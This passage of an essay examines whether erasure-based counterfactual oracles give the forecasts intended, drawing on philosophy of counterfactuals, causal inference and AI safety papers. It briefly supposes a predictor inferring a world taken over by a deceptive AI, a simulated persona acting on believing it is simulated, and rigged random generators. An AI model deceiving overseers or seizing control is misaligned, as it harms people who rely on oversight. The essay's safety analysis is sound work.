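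Lewis at first measured closeness by overall similarity, and Kit Fine found a counterexample. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more similar to ours than a world in ruins. In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking the criteria for closeness. The first is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to match actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations. Approximate resemblance after the worlds diverge counts for little or nothing.

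Suppose people read a forecast of 6 and the company earned 7.8. In the closest world where the device erased the forecast, history matches ours exactly until the draw, which comes out the other way. If the draw is a matter of chance, this breaks no law of nature. The company then earns 6. In another world, the device erases the forecast, but then a small miracle brings in an extra contract and the company still earns 7.8. Under Lewis's ranking, that world is farther from ours, because the matching profit doesn't outweigh the miracle.

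The random draw keeps the counterfactual change small. If the forecast were on every investor's screen and we asked what would have happened if nobody had read it, we would have to imagine thousands of people looking away at once. That would be either an enormous coincidence or the result of something earlier, such as a power cut, which would have had its own effect on profits. Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues that there are structural problems with both "most" and "similar" in accounts of this kind. Erasure is at least an easy case for these accounts, since everything up to the draw can stay exactly as it was.

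### Interventions and earlier chances

Pearl doesn't use similarity. To evaluate "had r been 0", we set r to 0 in the causal model, as before, and leave the rest of the model unchanged, including the background conditions, which he calls u. He says that these "mini-surgeries" on the model replace Lewis's miracles. In Armstrong's design only the draw determines r, so the surgery disconnects r from the draw and nothing else, and a real erasure makes the same change physically.

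The philosopher Brian Skyrms based counterfactuals on chances, or "propensities" in his own formulation. Suppose you decide against entering a lottery with 100 tickets. How confident should you be that you would have won with a ticket? The answer is 1%, the chance of winning given that you entered, as it stood just before you decided. If you don't know the chance, you average over the possibilities. Schultheis gives the example of a coin nobody flipped, whose chance of heads was either 30% or 60%, with equal probability. You should be 45% confident that it would have landed heads. In symbols,

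P(if A had happened, B would have) = Σ x × P(Ch(B | A) = x),

where Ch is the chance at the relevant earlier time and the sum runs over its possible values x.

This account needs a definite earlier time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that many counterfactuals don't have one. For example, there is no particular moment when it became settled that cats can't talk. The account also needs the "if" part to have had some chance of being true, because otherwise the conditional chance is undefined. Armstrong's design meets both requirements, since the draw happens at a particular moment and the chance of erasure just before it is one in a hundred.

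The three accounts differ slightly about what counts as random. Suppose the designers replace the draw with a list of random digits printed last year. The list is independent of this quarter's profits, which is all Pearl's account requires. On a strict view of chance, though, this quarter's erasure was already certain or impossible before the quarter began. If this quarter's digit means "do not erase", the chance of erasure is zero, and Skyrms's conditional chance is undefined unless we use the chances from before the printing. On Lewis's account, an erasure would then require either a different digit last year or a small miracle today. A die rolled after the predictor has answered satisfies all three accounts.

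### An eraser that fails in storms

Now suppose the designers save money by using lost connections as their random event. Whenever the line to the users goes down, nobody gets the forecast and the scorer grades it. Storms occur in 20% of quarters, and the line fails in half of the stormy quarters but only 5% of the calm ones. If nobody reads a forecast, the company earns 2 in a stormy quarter and 7 in a calm one.

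If someone simply cut the line, whatever the weather, the expected profit would be

E(F | do(E)) = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.

But the predictor learns from quarters in which the line failed. Those make up 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% of all quarters, and 10 of the 14 percentage points are stormy. So

E(F | E) = (0.10 × 2 + 0.04 × 7) / 0.14 ≈ 3.4.

A predictor that answers 3.4 has correctly inferred from the failed line that a storm was likely, much as looking only at unread forecasts selected for market panics. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) illustrate this kind of inference in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how people could safely use AI systems that only predict. In their example, if we suppose that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we have to conclude that it was already in the ground yesterday.

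People who read a forecast of 3.4 will want to know what the company would have earned that quarter if they hadn't read the forecast. The answer is not even 6, because the line working is evidence of calm weather.

| Quarters | Share that are stormy | Average profit if nobody reads the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Line failed | 71% | 3.4 |
| All | 20% | 6 |
| Line worked | 12% | 6.4 |

The three averages agree if the line fails independently of the weather. To state the condition in general, let F₀ be what the company would earn in a given quarter if nobody read the forecast, whether or not anybody does, and let z again be everything the predictor can see when it answers. Then

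E(F | E, z) = E(F₀ | E, z) = E(F₀ | z).

The first step holds because nobody reads the forecast in an erased quarter, so the actual profit is F₀. The second step assumes that, given z, whether the erasure happens is independent of F₀. The last expression is what an intervention would give. Under this assumption, it is also the average of F₀ over the quarters in which people read the forecast, which are the quarters Armstrong's claim is about.

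This assumption goes beyond what Armstrong used to work out the predictor's best answer. He needed the erasure to be independent of the answer, and the answer to have no effect on what follows an erasure. The unreliable line meets both conditions, because it fails just as often whatever the forecast, and when it fails the forecast influences nobody. The predictor therefore gets its best expected score by answering 3.4, and the definition of 3.4 isn't circular. So the definition can avoid circularity and still give the wrong answer about what would have happened.

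If the predictor can see the weather before it answers, the problem disappears. It answers 2 in storms and 7 otherwise, and both figures are right whether or not the line fails. Designers who have kept weather records could also correct the training. Pearl gives the standard formula, which takes the results for each kind of weather separately and weights them by how common that weather is among all quarters instead of among the erased ones:

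P(Y = y if we set X to x) = Σ P(y | x, s) × P(s),

with the sum running over the values of s, here storm and calm. That brings the 3.4 back to 6. But the correction works only for common causes that somebody has thought of and recorded. A proper random draw takes care of the others as well.

### The disease and the magazine

The storm example also seems to count against Skyrms, because his account uses conditional chances, and the chance of a storm given a failed line is 71%. Schwarz, in *Subjunctive credence and statistical chance*, discusses a case with the same structure, which he credits to John Hawthorne by way of Sarah Moss. A rare disease makes people likely to perform a certain movement, and anyone who has the disease and makes the movement dies. In Schwarz's version, 10% of people have the disease, and 99% of them make the movement, compared with 1% of everyone else. Among people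 who make the movement, about 92% have the disease and die. Yet if you are asked whether you would die if you made the movement, you should answer "probably not", because you probably don't have the disease and the movement wouldn't give it to you.

Schwarz concludes that Skyrms's chances can't be mere statistics. Either you already have the disease, and the chance of dying given the movement is 1, or you don't, and it is practically 0. You think there is a 10% probability that you have the disease, so the expected chance is 10%, the intuitive answer. He compares the case to that of a magazine bought mostly by women, since a man who bought a copy would not become a woman.

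The same applies to the weather if it is settled before the line fails or holds. The expected profit given erasure is then already either 2 or 7, and the average weighted by probability is 6. On this reading, Skyrms's account agrees with Pearl's. Lewis's does too, because the closest world in which the line failed has the same past as ours, including the weather.

The 3.4 fits one reading of "would have". On that reading, someone might say that if the line had gone down, there would probably have been a storm. Philosophers call this *backtracking*, because it changes the past to explain how the "if" part came about. In an example from Frank Jackson, a friend sits on the edge of a roof and then climbs down safely. If she had jumped, she would have fallen to her death. But we can also say that if she had jumped, she would have put a net there first, because she isn't the sort of person to jump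 without one. An investor who wants to know what difference the forecast made needs a counterfactual that doesn't backtrack. With a random draw, she doesn't have to choose between the two readings, because there is no explanation to backtrack to.

### A strike after publication

Suppose the designers have fixed the eraser so that it now works at random, and the company's baseline is exactly 6. The predictor predicts 6, people read the forecast, and the company is on course to earn 7.8. Then the workers go on strike over an issue unrelated to the forecast. The strike reduces the profit by 2, so the company earns 5.8. A strike was so unlikely beforehand that the possibility of one had no noticeable effect on the estimate.

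If nobody had read the forecast, the company would have earned 4, because the strike would have happened anyway. The predictor's figure is still 6, which was the right figure to give at the time.

The three steps of Pearl's method, which gave the 8 earlier, show why the two figures differ. First we infer the background conditions from what happened (*abduction*). With a forecast of 6 we expected a profit of 7.8, so the actual profit of 5.8 means that something cost the company 2, and we know from the newspapers that it was the strike. Then we change the model so that nobody reads the forecast (*action*). Finally we recompute the profit with the inferred background conditions (*prediction*) and get 6 − 2 = 4. The predictor took only the last two steps, because it had nothing to infer from when it answered. It averaged over the prior distribution of background conditions, P(u), whereas in hindsight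 we use P(u | e), where e is everything we have observed since.

An example named after the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows that people reason this way. Someone invites you to bet that a coin will land heads. You decline, and it lands heads. They say, "See, if you had bet heads, you would have won!" Nearly everyone accepts this, although just before you declined, the chance of winning given a bet was only 50%. We hold the result of the toss fixed when we judge the claim, because your bet would not have affected the coin.

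The coin example is awkward for Lewis because his ranking gave little or no weight to matching particular facts after the worlds diverge, which is how he dealt with the Nixon example. The coin is tossed after you decline, so if you had bet, a world where it lands tails should be as close to ours as one where it lands heads. It should then be false that you would have won. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. The puzzle also arises without chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* gives Sanford's example that if we had bought one more artichoke this morning, we would have had enough for everyone at dinner tonight. That is true because of how many people came to dinner, which happened after the shopping.

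*What is a counterfactual*, an introduction to Pearl's ideas, explains the difficulty with a game of dice. To say how a game would have gone if you had played differently, you need to know whether you would have got the same roll or a new one. You can predict the average result of a change of play from the rules and the odds, but you can't work out from them whether the roll would have been the same.

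The same question arises about the strike. Suppose the workers read the forecast of 6, decided that the company could afford to pay them more, and walked out when it refused. Without the forecast there would have been no strike, and the company would have earned 6. The forecast and the profit of 5.8 are the same in both stories, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the right answer in hindsight is 4 or 6 without knowing what caused the strike.

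Schultheis offers a way to build this into Skyrms's account, which she thinks needs repair for another reason. Suppose you learn that a coin nobody flipped would have landed heads. You are now certain of the counterfactual, so by Skyrms's formula you must also be certain that the chance of heads was 1. But it could be true of a fair coin that it would have landed heads. Schultheis proves that the formula rules out chances between 0 and 1 whenever you are unsure whether the counterfactual is true. Her replacement uses the chance of the "then" part given both the "if" part and whatever we *hold fixed*. She suggests borrowing Dorothy Edgington's theory of what that is, on which we hold fixed everything before the "if" part and any later facts that don't causally depend on it. That covers the coin, the dinner guests and a strike that has nothing to do with the forecast.

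### How the 6 and the 4 are related

As with the 6 and the 8 earlier, the forecast is an average of the hindsight figures. Suppose unrelated strikes happen in one quarter out of ten and always cost the company 2. A good predictor that can't foresee them will predict 5.8. In hindsight, we would say the company would have earned 6 in nine of the ten quarters and 4 in the other, which also averages 5.8.

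Erasures can test this average but usually not the individual figures. Pearl separates *prospective* counterfactuals, about the average result of an action, from *retrospective* ones, about cases whose outcome we already know. A randomized experiment can measure the first kind but often not the second. Suppose 70% of treated patients recover in a drug trial, against 50% of untreated ones. The share of recovered treated patients who recovered because of the drug could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, and even a larger trial couldn't narrow that range, because it wouldn't show how many of them would have recovered without the drug.

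Pearl mentions an exception for linear systems, where an experiment that can estimate the average effect of an action can also estimate the expected result in hindsight. If reading the forecast adds 1.8 to profit in every quarter, erasures reveal the 1.8, and subtracting it from 5.8 gives the 4 without any separate study of the strike. But this fails if the effect varies from quarter to quarter. In the version of the example where the company's unread profit is either 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 adds 2.4 to a weak quarter and 1.2 to a strong one, which is still 1.8 on average. After a profit of 9.2, subtracting the average gives 7.4, although the company would have earned 8.

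### Hájek's argument about chance

So far we have assumed that there is some figure the company would have earned. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek argues against claims of this sort. One example is "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally". According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that all the air in the office would tunnel through the walls, so if I were there, I might not breathe normally. But if I might not, Hájek argues, it is false that I would. Almost every claim about what would have happened faces some such chance. He therefore holds, as he puts it in *Counterfactual scepticism and antecedent-contextualism*, that most of the counterfactuals anyone has ever uttered or thought are false.

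The argument applies to our company even without quantum mechanics. If the company's unread profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, "it would have earned 6" is false on any account, because it never earns 6. Even "it would have earned at least 4" fails Hájek's test, because the warehouse might have burned down.

Philosophers have disputed nearly every step of Hájek's argument. Karen Lewis argues that in ordinary conversation we ignore remote possibilities like tunnelling air, and that the "would" claim is true in that setting. Critics including Hájek reply that she must deny either the physics or the step from "there would be some chance" to "it might". Her proposal would also do little for the company, because an even split between 4 and 8 is not a remote possibility.

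Hannes Leitgeb counts a "would" claim as true if the chance of the outcome is high enough. This makes most everyday counterfactuals true, but claims that are true separately may not be true together. Suppose each of the 26 companies in Armstrong and O'Rorke's economy had a 99% chance of making a profit without a forecast. If 99% is high enough, then each of them would have made a profit. But if their fortunes are independent, the chance that all 26 would have made a profit is only 77%, which may not be high enough.

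Others deny that "might not" rules out "would". Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which he calls counterfacts, though nobody can observe them. On his view, the chance that the air would tunnel out makes it hard to know that I would breathe normally, but doesn't make that claim false. Moss's *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility* argues that we should give very low credence to the claim that a coin would land heads every time in a million flips, but that we can't know the claim is false without flipping the coin. Hájek rejects counterfacts in *Contra counterfactism*. Alexander Kocurek's middle position is that most such claims are neither true nor false but unsettled, like claims about tomorrow's coin toss.

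### Stating an expectation instead

Armstrong's predictor only needs to output an expected value, not what the company would have earned, and Hájek's argument is compatible with that. The argument itself assumes that if I were in my office, there *would be* some chance of the air tunnelling out, so he can't object to every counterfactual about chances. He objects to inferring from a chance below 1 that something would happen.

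"If the device had erased the forecast, the company's expected profit would have been 6" is wrong if "expected" refers to chances in the world and the company's underlying strength was settled before the draw. Given that strength, the expected profit was either 4 or 8. The 6 comes from the predictor's uncertainty about which it was, just as the 45% came from not knowing which coin had been left unflipped. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, describes the general pattern with an imaginary expert who reasons faultlessly and always knows as much about the world as anyone could at the time. Our probability for a counterfactual should be what we expect the expert's conditional probability to be. Here the expert's expected profit would be 4 or 8, and the predictor's is 6 because it can't tell which of the two the expert would give.

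The safest wording uses no counterfactual: "Just before the draw, given what the predictor knew, the best estimate of profit in the event of erasure was 6." This describes an actual moment in the past, and Hájek has no objection to it. It also doesn't require counterfacts, or even a single figure F₀ for every quarter. If profit after an erasure were pure chance until the end, there might be no fact about what the company would have earned after an erasure in a quarter when people read the forecast. The average over erased quarters would still exist, and the predictor could still be right about it.

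Armstrong's phrase is therefore correct as a claim about the future. If the erasure is independent of everything that affects profits and that the predictor can't see, E(F | E) is the best advance estimate of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. It remains the best estimate after people have read it, until we learn something new about the quarter. After that it is out of date, and anyone who treats it as the hindsight answer can be badly mistaken. For example, after the unrelated strike, a shareholder who compares the actual profit of 5.8 with the forecast of 6 will conclude that publishing the forecast cost the company 0.2. But the company would have earned only 4 without publication, so publication actually added 1.8.

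## What remains in the world where one answer is erased

Erasure deletes one answer from one predictor, and investors who don't get that answer can look for another. Crediting publication with 1.8 of the company's profit assumes that investors would otherwise have had no forecast at all, which erasure doesn't guarantee.

Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated the simplest case, in which users put the same question to a second predictor after the device erases the first predictor's answer, and they forbade it. Let E₁ be the erasure of the first answer and E₂ the erasure of the second. The first predictor gets a score whenever E₁ happens, so its best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected profit if nobody reads that one answer. Its users wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit if nobody reads either answer.

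They put no numbers on the difference, but we can work some out from the rule of their invented economy. Suppose each device erases one answer in ten, and users turn to the second predictor only when they have lost the first answer. If the device erases the second answer too, nobody reads anything and the company earns 6, so the second predictor answers 6. The first predictor has to allow for the second. Nine times in ten, investors will read that 6 and the company will earn 7.8. Its best answer is therefore

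0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62.

With a third predictor in reserve behind the second, the first predictor's answer would be about 8.66. As the reserve grows, that answer approaches 10.5, the self-confirming forecast.

### Two firms, two erasure devices

In that example one predictor was last in line, and its answer was still 6. Hudson and Treutlein describe a worse case in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own erasure predictor about semiconductor prices. Each predictor answers as though nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other firm's.

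Suppose two such firms forecast our company's profit, and call their answers a and b. When a device erases one firm's forecast, investors read the other's. The first predictor's score comes only from quarters in which investors read b, and the second's only from quarters in which they read a. If investors can always fall back on the other forecast, then

a = 4.2 + 0.6b and b = 4.2 + 0.6a.

The only solution is a = b = 10.5. Both devices work as designed, but the two predictors still reach the figure that erasure was supposed to avoid.

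If the devices are independent and each erases one answer in ten, both forecasts sometimes disappear together. The first equation becomes

a = 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6b) + 0.1 × 6,

the second changes in the same way, and both answers come to about 9.52. If the two firms use one random draw, so that they lose both forecasts or neither, both answers are 6.

| Arrangement | Answers |
|---|---|
| One predictor, no substitute | 6 |
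| Two predictors, one shared random draw | 6 and 6 |
| A second predictor that users consult only after an erasure | 7.62 and 6 |
| Two predictors, independent draws | 9.52 and 9.52 |
| Two predictors, and investors can always read the other one | 10.5 and 10.5 |

Armstrong's independence condition holds throughout. In the quarters that determine the first predictor's score, nobody has read its answer, so a different answer would not have changed the profit. Neither answer's definition has a loop by itself, but the two together do, because a depends on b, and b depends on what the company earns when investors read a.

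The predictors' scores don't reveal this, since each forecast is right on average in the quarters when its own device erased it. Comparing profits with and without one firm's forecast doesn't reveal much either because, as Hudson and Treutlein put it, losing one member makes little difference to a collection of oracles. With independent draws, the two forecasts together raise the company's profit by 3.91, from 6 to 9.91. But the company earns about 9.91 when investors read the first firm's forecast and still averages 9.52 when they can't, so that forecast seems to add only 0.39, because the other firm's forecast nearly always stands in for it.

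The earlier problem of several correct answers also recurs. Depositors at the bank with three self-confirming forecasts might read two newspapers, each with its own erasure predictor. If both papers print 90%, each paper's forecast is correct for the days when only the other paper appears. The same is true if both print 10%.

Hudson and Treutlein's claim that only self-confirming predictions can be in equilibrium here isn't quite right. The traffic service has no self-confirming forecast, because the road fills when it forecasts "clear" and empties when it forecasts "jammed". But with two such services, one could always forecast "clear" and the other always "jammed". When the first service's forecast is erased, drivers see only "jammed" and stay away, so the road is clear. When the second's is erased, drivers see only "clear" and the road jams. Each service is therefore right whenever its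 forecast is erased, even though the two contradict each other every day.

### How strongly the feedback returns

Researchers who study performative prediction have begun to work out when several predictors will settle down. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, record who affects whom in a table of numbers, or matrix. The entry in row i and column j says how far a change by learner j can move the best response of learner i. For our two firms, when investors can always read the other forecast, it is

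| | First firm's forecast | Second firm's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the first firm's best answer by | 0 | 0.6 |
| Moves the second firm's best answer by | 0.6 | 0 |

Erasure puts the zeros on the diagonal, where a learner's influence on itself would go, and leaves the other entries unchanged. If the first firm raised its forecast by 1, the second firm's forecast would eventually rise by 0.6, which would raise the first firm's best answer by 0.36.

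Stability depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks with each round of retraining. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if it is below 1, learners that keep retraining on the latest data converge to a single stable point, wherever they start. For our two firms it is 0.6. If both begin at 6, their forecasts go to 7.8, then 8.88, and on towards 10.5, the same figures that a single forecaster produced when it kept correcting itself. In one of the paper's examples, learners form a ring and each affects only the next, with strength c. The spectral radius is c however many learners the ring contains, even though no learner affects itself directly.

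Above 1 the guarantee fails, and in some constructed cases learners that see only their own part of the system keep making serious errors. Suppose the company's profit rose by 1.2 for each unit of forecast instead of 0.6. Two erasure predictors starting at 6 would go to 11.4, then 17.88, and keep climbing. A single erasure predictor would still answer 6, because its answer doesn't depend on how strongly investors react.

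The speed of learning can also matter. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several decision makers predicting the same outcome. They found settings in which cautious learners reach a stable and optimal result, and proved that learners who update too aggressively can behave chaotically. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a more reassuring result for learners whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If such a learner picks at random among the models it has used so far, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no fixed model would have done much better on the data the mixture produces. This holds however people respond to the forecasts, and it extends to many learners acting at once.

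None of this brings the answers back to 6. "Stable" only means that nobody has a reason to change their forecast, which is true when two firms both forecast 10.5.

### One predictor, asked twice

The substitute forecast can come from the same predictor. As we saw earlier, its answer drifts from 6 towards 10.5 when investors rephrase a question after an erasure. The same equation covers two firms if s is the chance that investors who lose an answer find an equivalent one, either from a rival firm or by asking again. Independent draws gave s = 0.9 and a shared draw gave s = 0.

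Investors might not even have to ask again to learn the erased forecast. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a predictor's answers to different questions can be logically connected, so people can infer information about a hidden answer from the others. If the device erases the profit forecast but investors can still read the revenue and cost forecasts, they can subtract costs from revenue to get the profit forecast.

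Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure event, which prevents this. The reward for m questions is

R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)),

so the device erases all the answers or none of them. They offer this as a way to get more information out of each session, but it also keeps related answers from giving each other away. Somebody has to decide which questions are related, though. A forecast of steel prices may say a good deal about the profits of a shipbuilder.

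Forecasts issued on different dates cause the same problem. Suppose a predictor forecasts the company's annual profit every month. If the device erases February's answer, investors still have January's and will get March's. The February forecast is then for a year in which investors read almost the same forecast eleven times, so it will be close to 10.5. To get 6, the designers would have to make one draw for the whole year and withhold all twelve forecasts if the draw selects erasure. Training would then take longer, because such a year provides one erased case instead of up to twelve.

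### Readers who know that something is missing

Even if nothing replaces the forecast, people who expected it can notice its absence. The United States Department of Agriculture publishes monthly estimates of crop supply and demand on dates that traders know in advance. In October 2013, a government shutdown prevented that month's report. In *Was the Missing 2013 WASDE Missed?*, Adjemian, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that corn and soybean prices didn't make their usual moves on and around the day it was due, and uncertainty didn't resolve in the usual way. Goyal and Adjemian (2020) add that traders had less information to plan with and probably paid more to protect themselves against price changes.

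In Potato Grower's *USDA Data Vacuum Spurs Agricultural Uncertainty* (2013), one grain analyst calls the size of the harvest "just a big guessing game", and another says the uncertainty has affected his clients' willingness to take risks. USDA reports were also missing in January 2019, and according to *The 2019 Government Shutdown Increased Uncertainty in Major Agricultural Commodity Markets*, their absence made those markets more uncertain.

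These erasures were not random, since the shutdown also stopped the department's other reports and may itself have affected markets. We also can't tell how much of the uncertainty came from lacking the figures and how much came from knowing they had been due. But these cases show that when a scheduled forecast fails to appear, people don't carry on as if nobody had ever made forecasts.

Suppose the device erases the forecast, and investors in our company notice that one was due, grow cautious, and buy less, so the company earns 5. An erasure predictor will then answer 5. As with the traders who panicked at a missing forecast, there is no loop, and the answer is correct for the case where the forecast is erased. But it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know how the company would do if nobody published forecasts about it.

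Designers can make the gap less conspicuous. Suppose the predictor answers questions about a random half of the companies each quarter, nobody outside knows which half, and the device erases a tenth of those answers. Investors then see no forecast for 55% of companies. Only one in eleven of those gaps is due to an erasure, so investors learn very little from a missing forecast. The drawback is that they go without forecasts for more than half of the companies.

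### Imagining the predictor away

If deleting one answer leaves too much in place, we could ask the predictor about a world in which it doesn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein think this mostly shifts the problem to a replacement predictor. People in that world still want to know the company's profit, so they have a strong reason to build one. If they succeed, they will ask it the same question, and it too will answer for a world in which it doesn't exist. This chain of predictors can end in a self-confirming prediction even though the real world contains only one predictor. The earlier equation applies again, with s as the chance that people build a replacement in time. If s is one half, the answer is about 7.29.

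If several predictors already exist, each one predicts what would happen in a world with one fewer. Two predictors would both answer 7.8, because each predicts what would happen if investors read a single forecast of 6. Three would answer 8.88, and ten would answer about 10.45.

Supposing that nobody *can* build a predictor breaks the chain, but Hudson and Treutlein object that such a world is fundamentally unlike ours. In their example, a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on making AI safe, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the most advanced systems, because it would have nothing to delay. It is also hard to say what counts as a predictor. Trading programs and crowds of people in an asset bubble both make predictions that bring themselves about. Our company presumably plans its production around a sales forecast, so without forecasting it would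 no longer be the company whose profit we were asking about.

There is also the practical objection that no one can arrange for one quarter in a hundred to take place in a world where predictors are impossible, so there would be no outcomes to score.

A commenter on their post suggested a smaller change, in which predictors exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. People would have no reason to build a second predictor, since it would be as useless as the first. Another commenter doubted that being unable to read the first predictor would stop people from building another, but the proposal applied to all predictors. The closest people can come to this in practice is a shared random draw that makes every participating predictor unreadable for one quarter.

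### When the premise is too strange

Hubinger and colleagues consider a predictor that people steer by choosing what it assumes. They want it to assume that nobody pays attention to any powerful predictor. But people don't normally ignore a machine that is good at predicting the future, so the predictor will infer a reason why they did, and the likeliest reason may be something terrible. Their example is a world in which a deceptive AI has already taken over.

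The market panics mentioned earlier were a milder version of this effect. As a rough illustration, suppose a financial crisis strikes in one quarter in 1,000, and half of these crises make everyone ignore all forecasts. In an ordinary quarter, the chance that everyone ignores them is one in a million. A predictor told only that everyone ignored every forecast should then assign a probability of more than 99% to a crisis.

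Their remedy is close to Armstrong's. People commit in advance to ignoring the predictor whenever a truly random number comes up a certain way, and the predictor makes its prediction conditional on that outcome. Such a commitment is fairly ordinary, and the number has no cause that the predictor could infer anything from. However, the predictor must treat the number as random, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that no observation can guarantee this, since someone might have tampered with the generator.

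How much that matters depends on how improbable the supposed event is. If ten firms' devices each erase one forecast in ten, independently, all ten will erase at once about one time in ten billion. If a predictor thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has rigged all ten, then when it supposes that all ten forecasts were erased, it should consider rigging about 10,000 times as likely as coincidence. If the firms share a single draw, all ten forecasts are erased one time in ten, and an honest draw is about 100,000 times as likely as rigging. Sharing a draw therefore keeps the forecasts from influencing each other and also makes their joint erasure common enough that the predictor has little reason to suspect rigging.

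People in the imagined world can also come to suspect that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues describe a company that asks a predictor for simulated interviews with Bill Gates and acts on his advice. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions that his answers are being used to run a company, conclude that he is in a simulation, and act on that belief. People in a very improbable situation might draw the same conclusion. This seems unlikely to affect a profit forecast, and even less likely if erasures really occur, because the predictor can then learn from experience how investors behave without a forecast.

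Their more serious objection is that even if people ignore this predictor's output, other predictors may be trying to predict it, and people may read their predictions. They conclude that the predictor should make predictions about a world with no powerful AI systems. They also consider asking only about the past, which the predictor's answers can't affect. An investor can't use that approach to forecast next quarter's profit, and it requires the predictor to rule out being in the past itself.

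### Putting a simpler forecaster in its place

People look for another predictor when one is removed, so Hudson and Treutlein suggest supplying a replacement. The predictor makes its forecast as if a much simpler program, which always gives a fixed set of probabilities, were answering in its place. Investors in this hypothetical world still get the forecast they expected, so they don't notice a gap or build a replacement themselves. Using a simpler program also stops the regress described earlier.

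But the prediction now depends on the choice of substitute program. If the substitute announces 6, the predictor answers 7.8, and if it announces 10, the predictor answers 10.2. Hudson and Treutlein warn that the predictor must not influence the choice of substitute. They think specifying one could be quite easy. That is true of the program, but someone must still decide which figure it should announce.

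A firm could try out this world, unlike one without predictors. In a random tenth of quarters, it could publish the simple program's figure instead of its predictor's, and score the predictor on what the company went on to earn. Investors would have to accept that one forecast in ten came from a crude program, without being told which. Rival predictors would still be a problem, because replacing one firm's forecast leaves the others in place.

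When the substitute's figure is closer to the one investors will really read, the imagined world is closer to the real one and the published forecast is more accurate, but more of that forecast is also due to the influence of forecasts. An ordinary erasure predictor with no rivals publishes 6, which is too low by 1.8. If the substitute announces 6, the predictor publishes 7.8 and the company earns 8.88, so the forecast is too low by 1.08. If the substitute announces 7.8, the predictor publishes 8.88, which is too low by about 0.65. At 10.5 the error is zero, and the predictor is back at the self-confirming answer.

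Erasing one answer changes nothing in the world before the draw, so it does well by Lewis's standard of closeness, but other forecasts can bring back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. Abolishing all predictors would stop that influence, but it would also change the economy they were forecasting.

A sensible rule is to erase, along with the predictor's answer, only the forecasts that respond to it, directly or through other forecasters, and that investors would use in its place. Suppose a stockbroker predicts a profit of 5 every quarter, whatever anyone else says, and investors read his forecast when the predictor's answer is missing. The company then earns 7.2, and the predictor answers 7.2. Like the weather, the broker's forecast influences the profit but doesn't depend on what the predictor says, so it can stay in the erased world without creating a loop.

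A firm needs only one erasure event for its own related questions. When rival firms make forecasts, they must all agree to use the same draw, and a single firm that stays out can undo the agreement. If two firms share a draw while a third uses its own, and investors turn to whichever forecast is left, all three answers go back to about 9.52.

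## Whether a predictor inside the world can state its own counterfactuals

A shared draw can keep rival forecasts out of the erased world, but the predictor is still part of that world. It runs on a computer there and computes its answer whether or not the device later deletes that answer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how a reasoner inside the world should reason about counterfactuals.

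"Embedded Agency" compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and looking at pictures. He can work out what each button would do because he is outside the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is too small to hold a complete model of it, she is made of the same parts as everything else, and there may be copies of her. Her own choice is also a fact about the world, and she may be able to work it out before she makes it.

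An *embedded predictor* is in Emmy's position, since its own computation is part of the world it predicts.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

To show how self-knowledge can go wrong, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and whose only goal is to get money. The agent is a short program that has access to its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whichever bill it takes. The program looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

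One such statement, S, is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The agent can prove S, even though it looks false.

1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof, sees that 5 beats 0, and takes the five.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true too, because the agent does not take the ten, and in formal logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true.
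3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much by examining the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem (1955) covers exactly this situation. It states that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof is valid, and the agent makes S true by acting on it. The problem doesn't require unlimited computing power either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

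Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making the ten the default. An agent that searches for short proofs first and acts on whichever it finds will take the ten here. But if someone rewrites the environment as an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the false statement can have the shorter proof.

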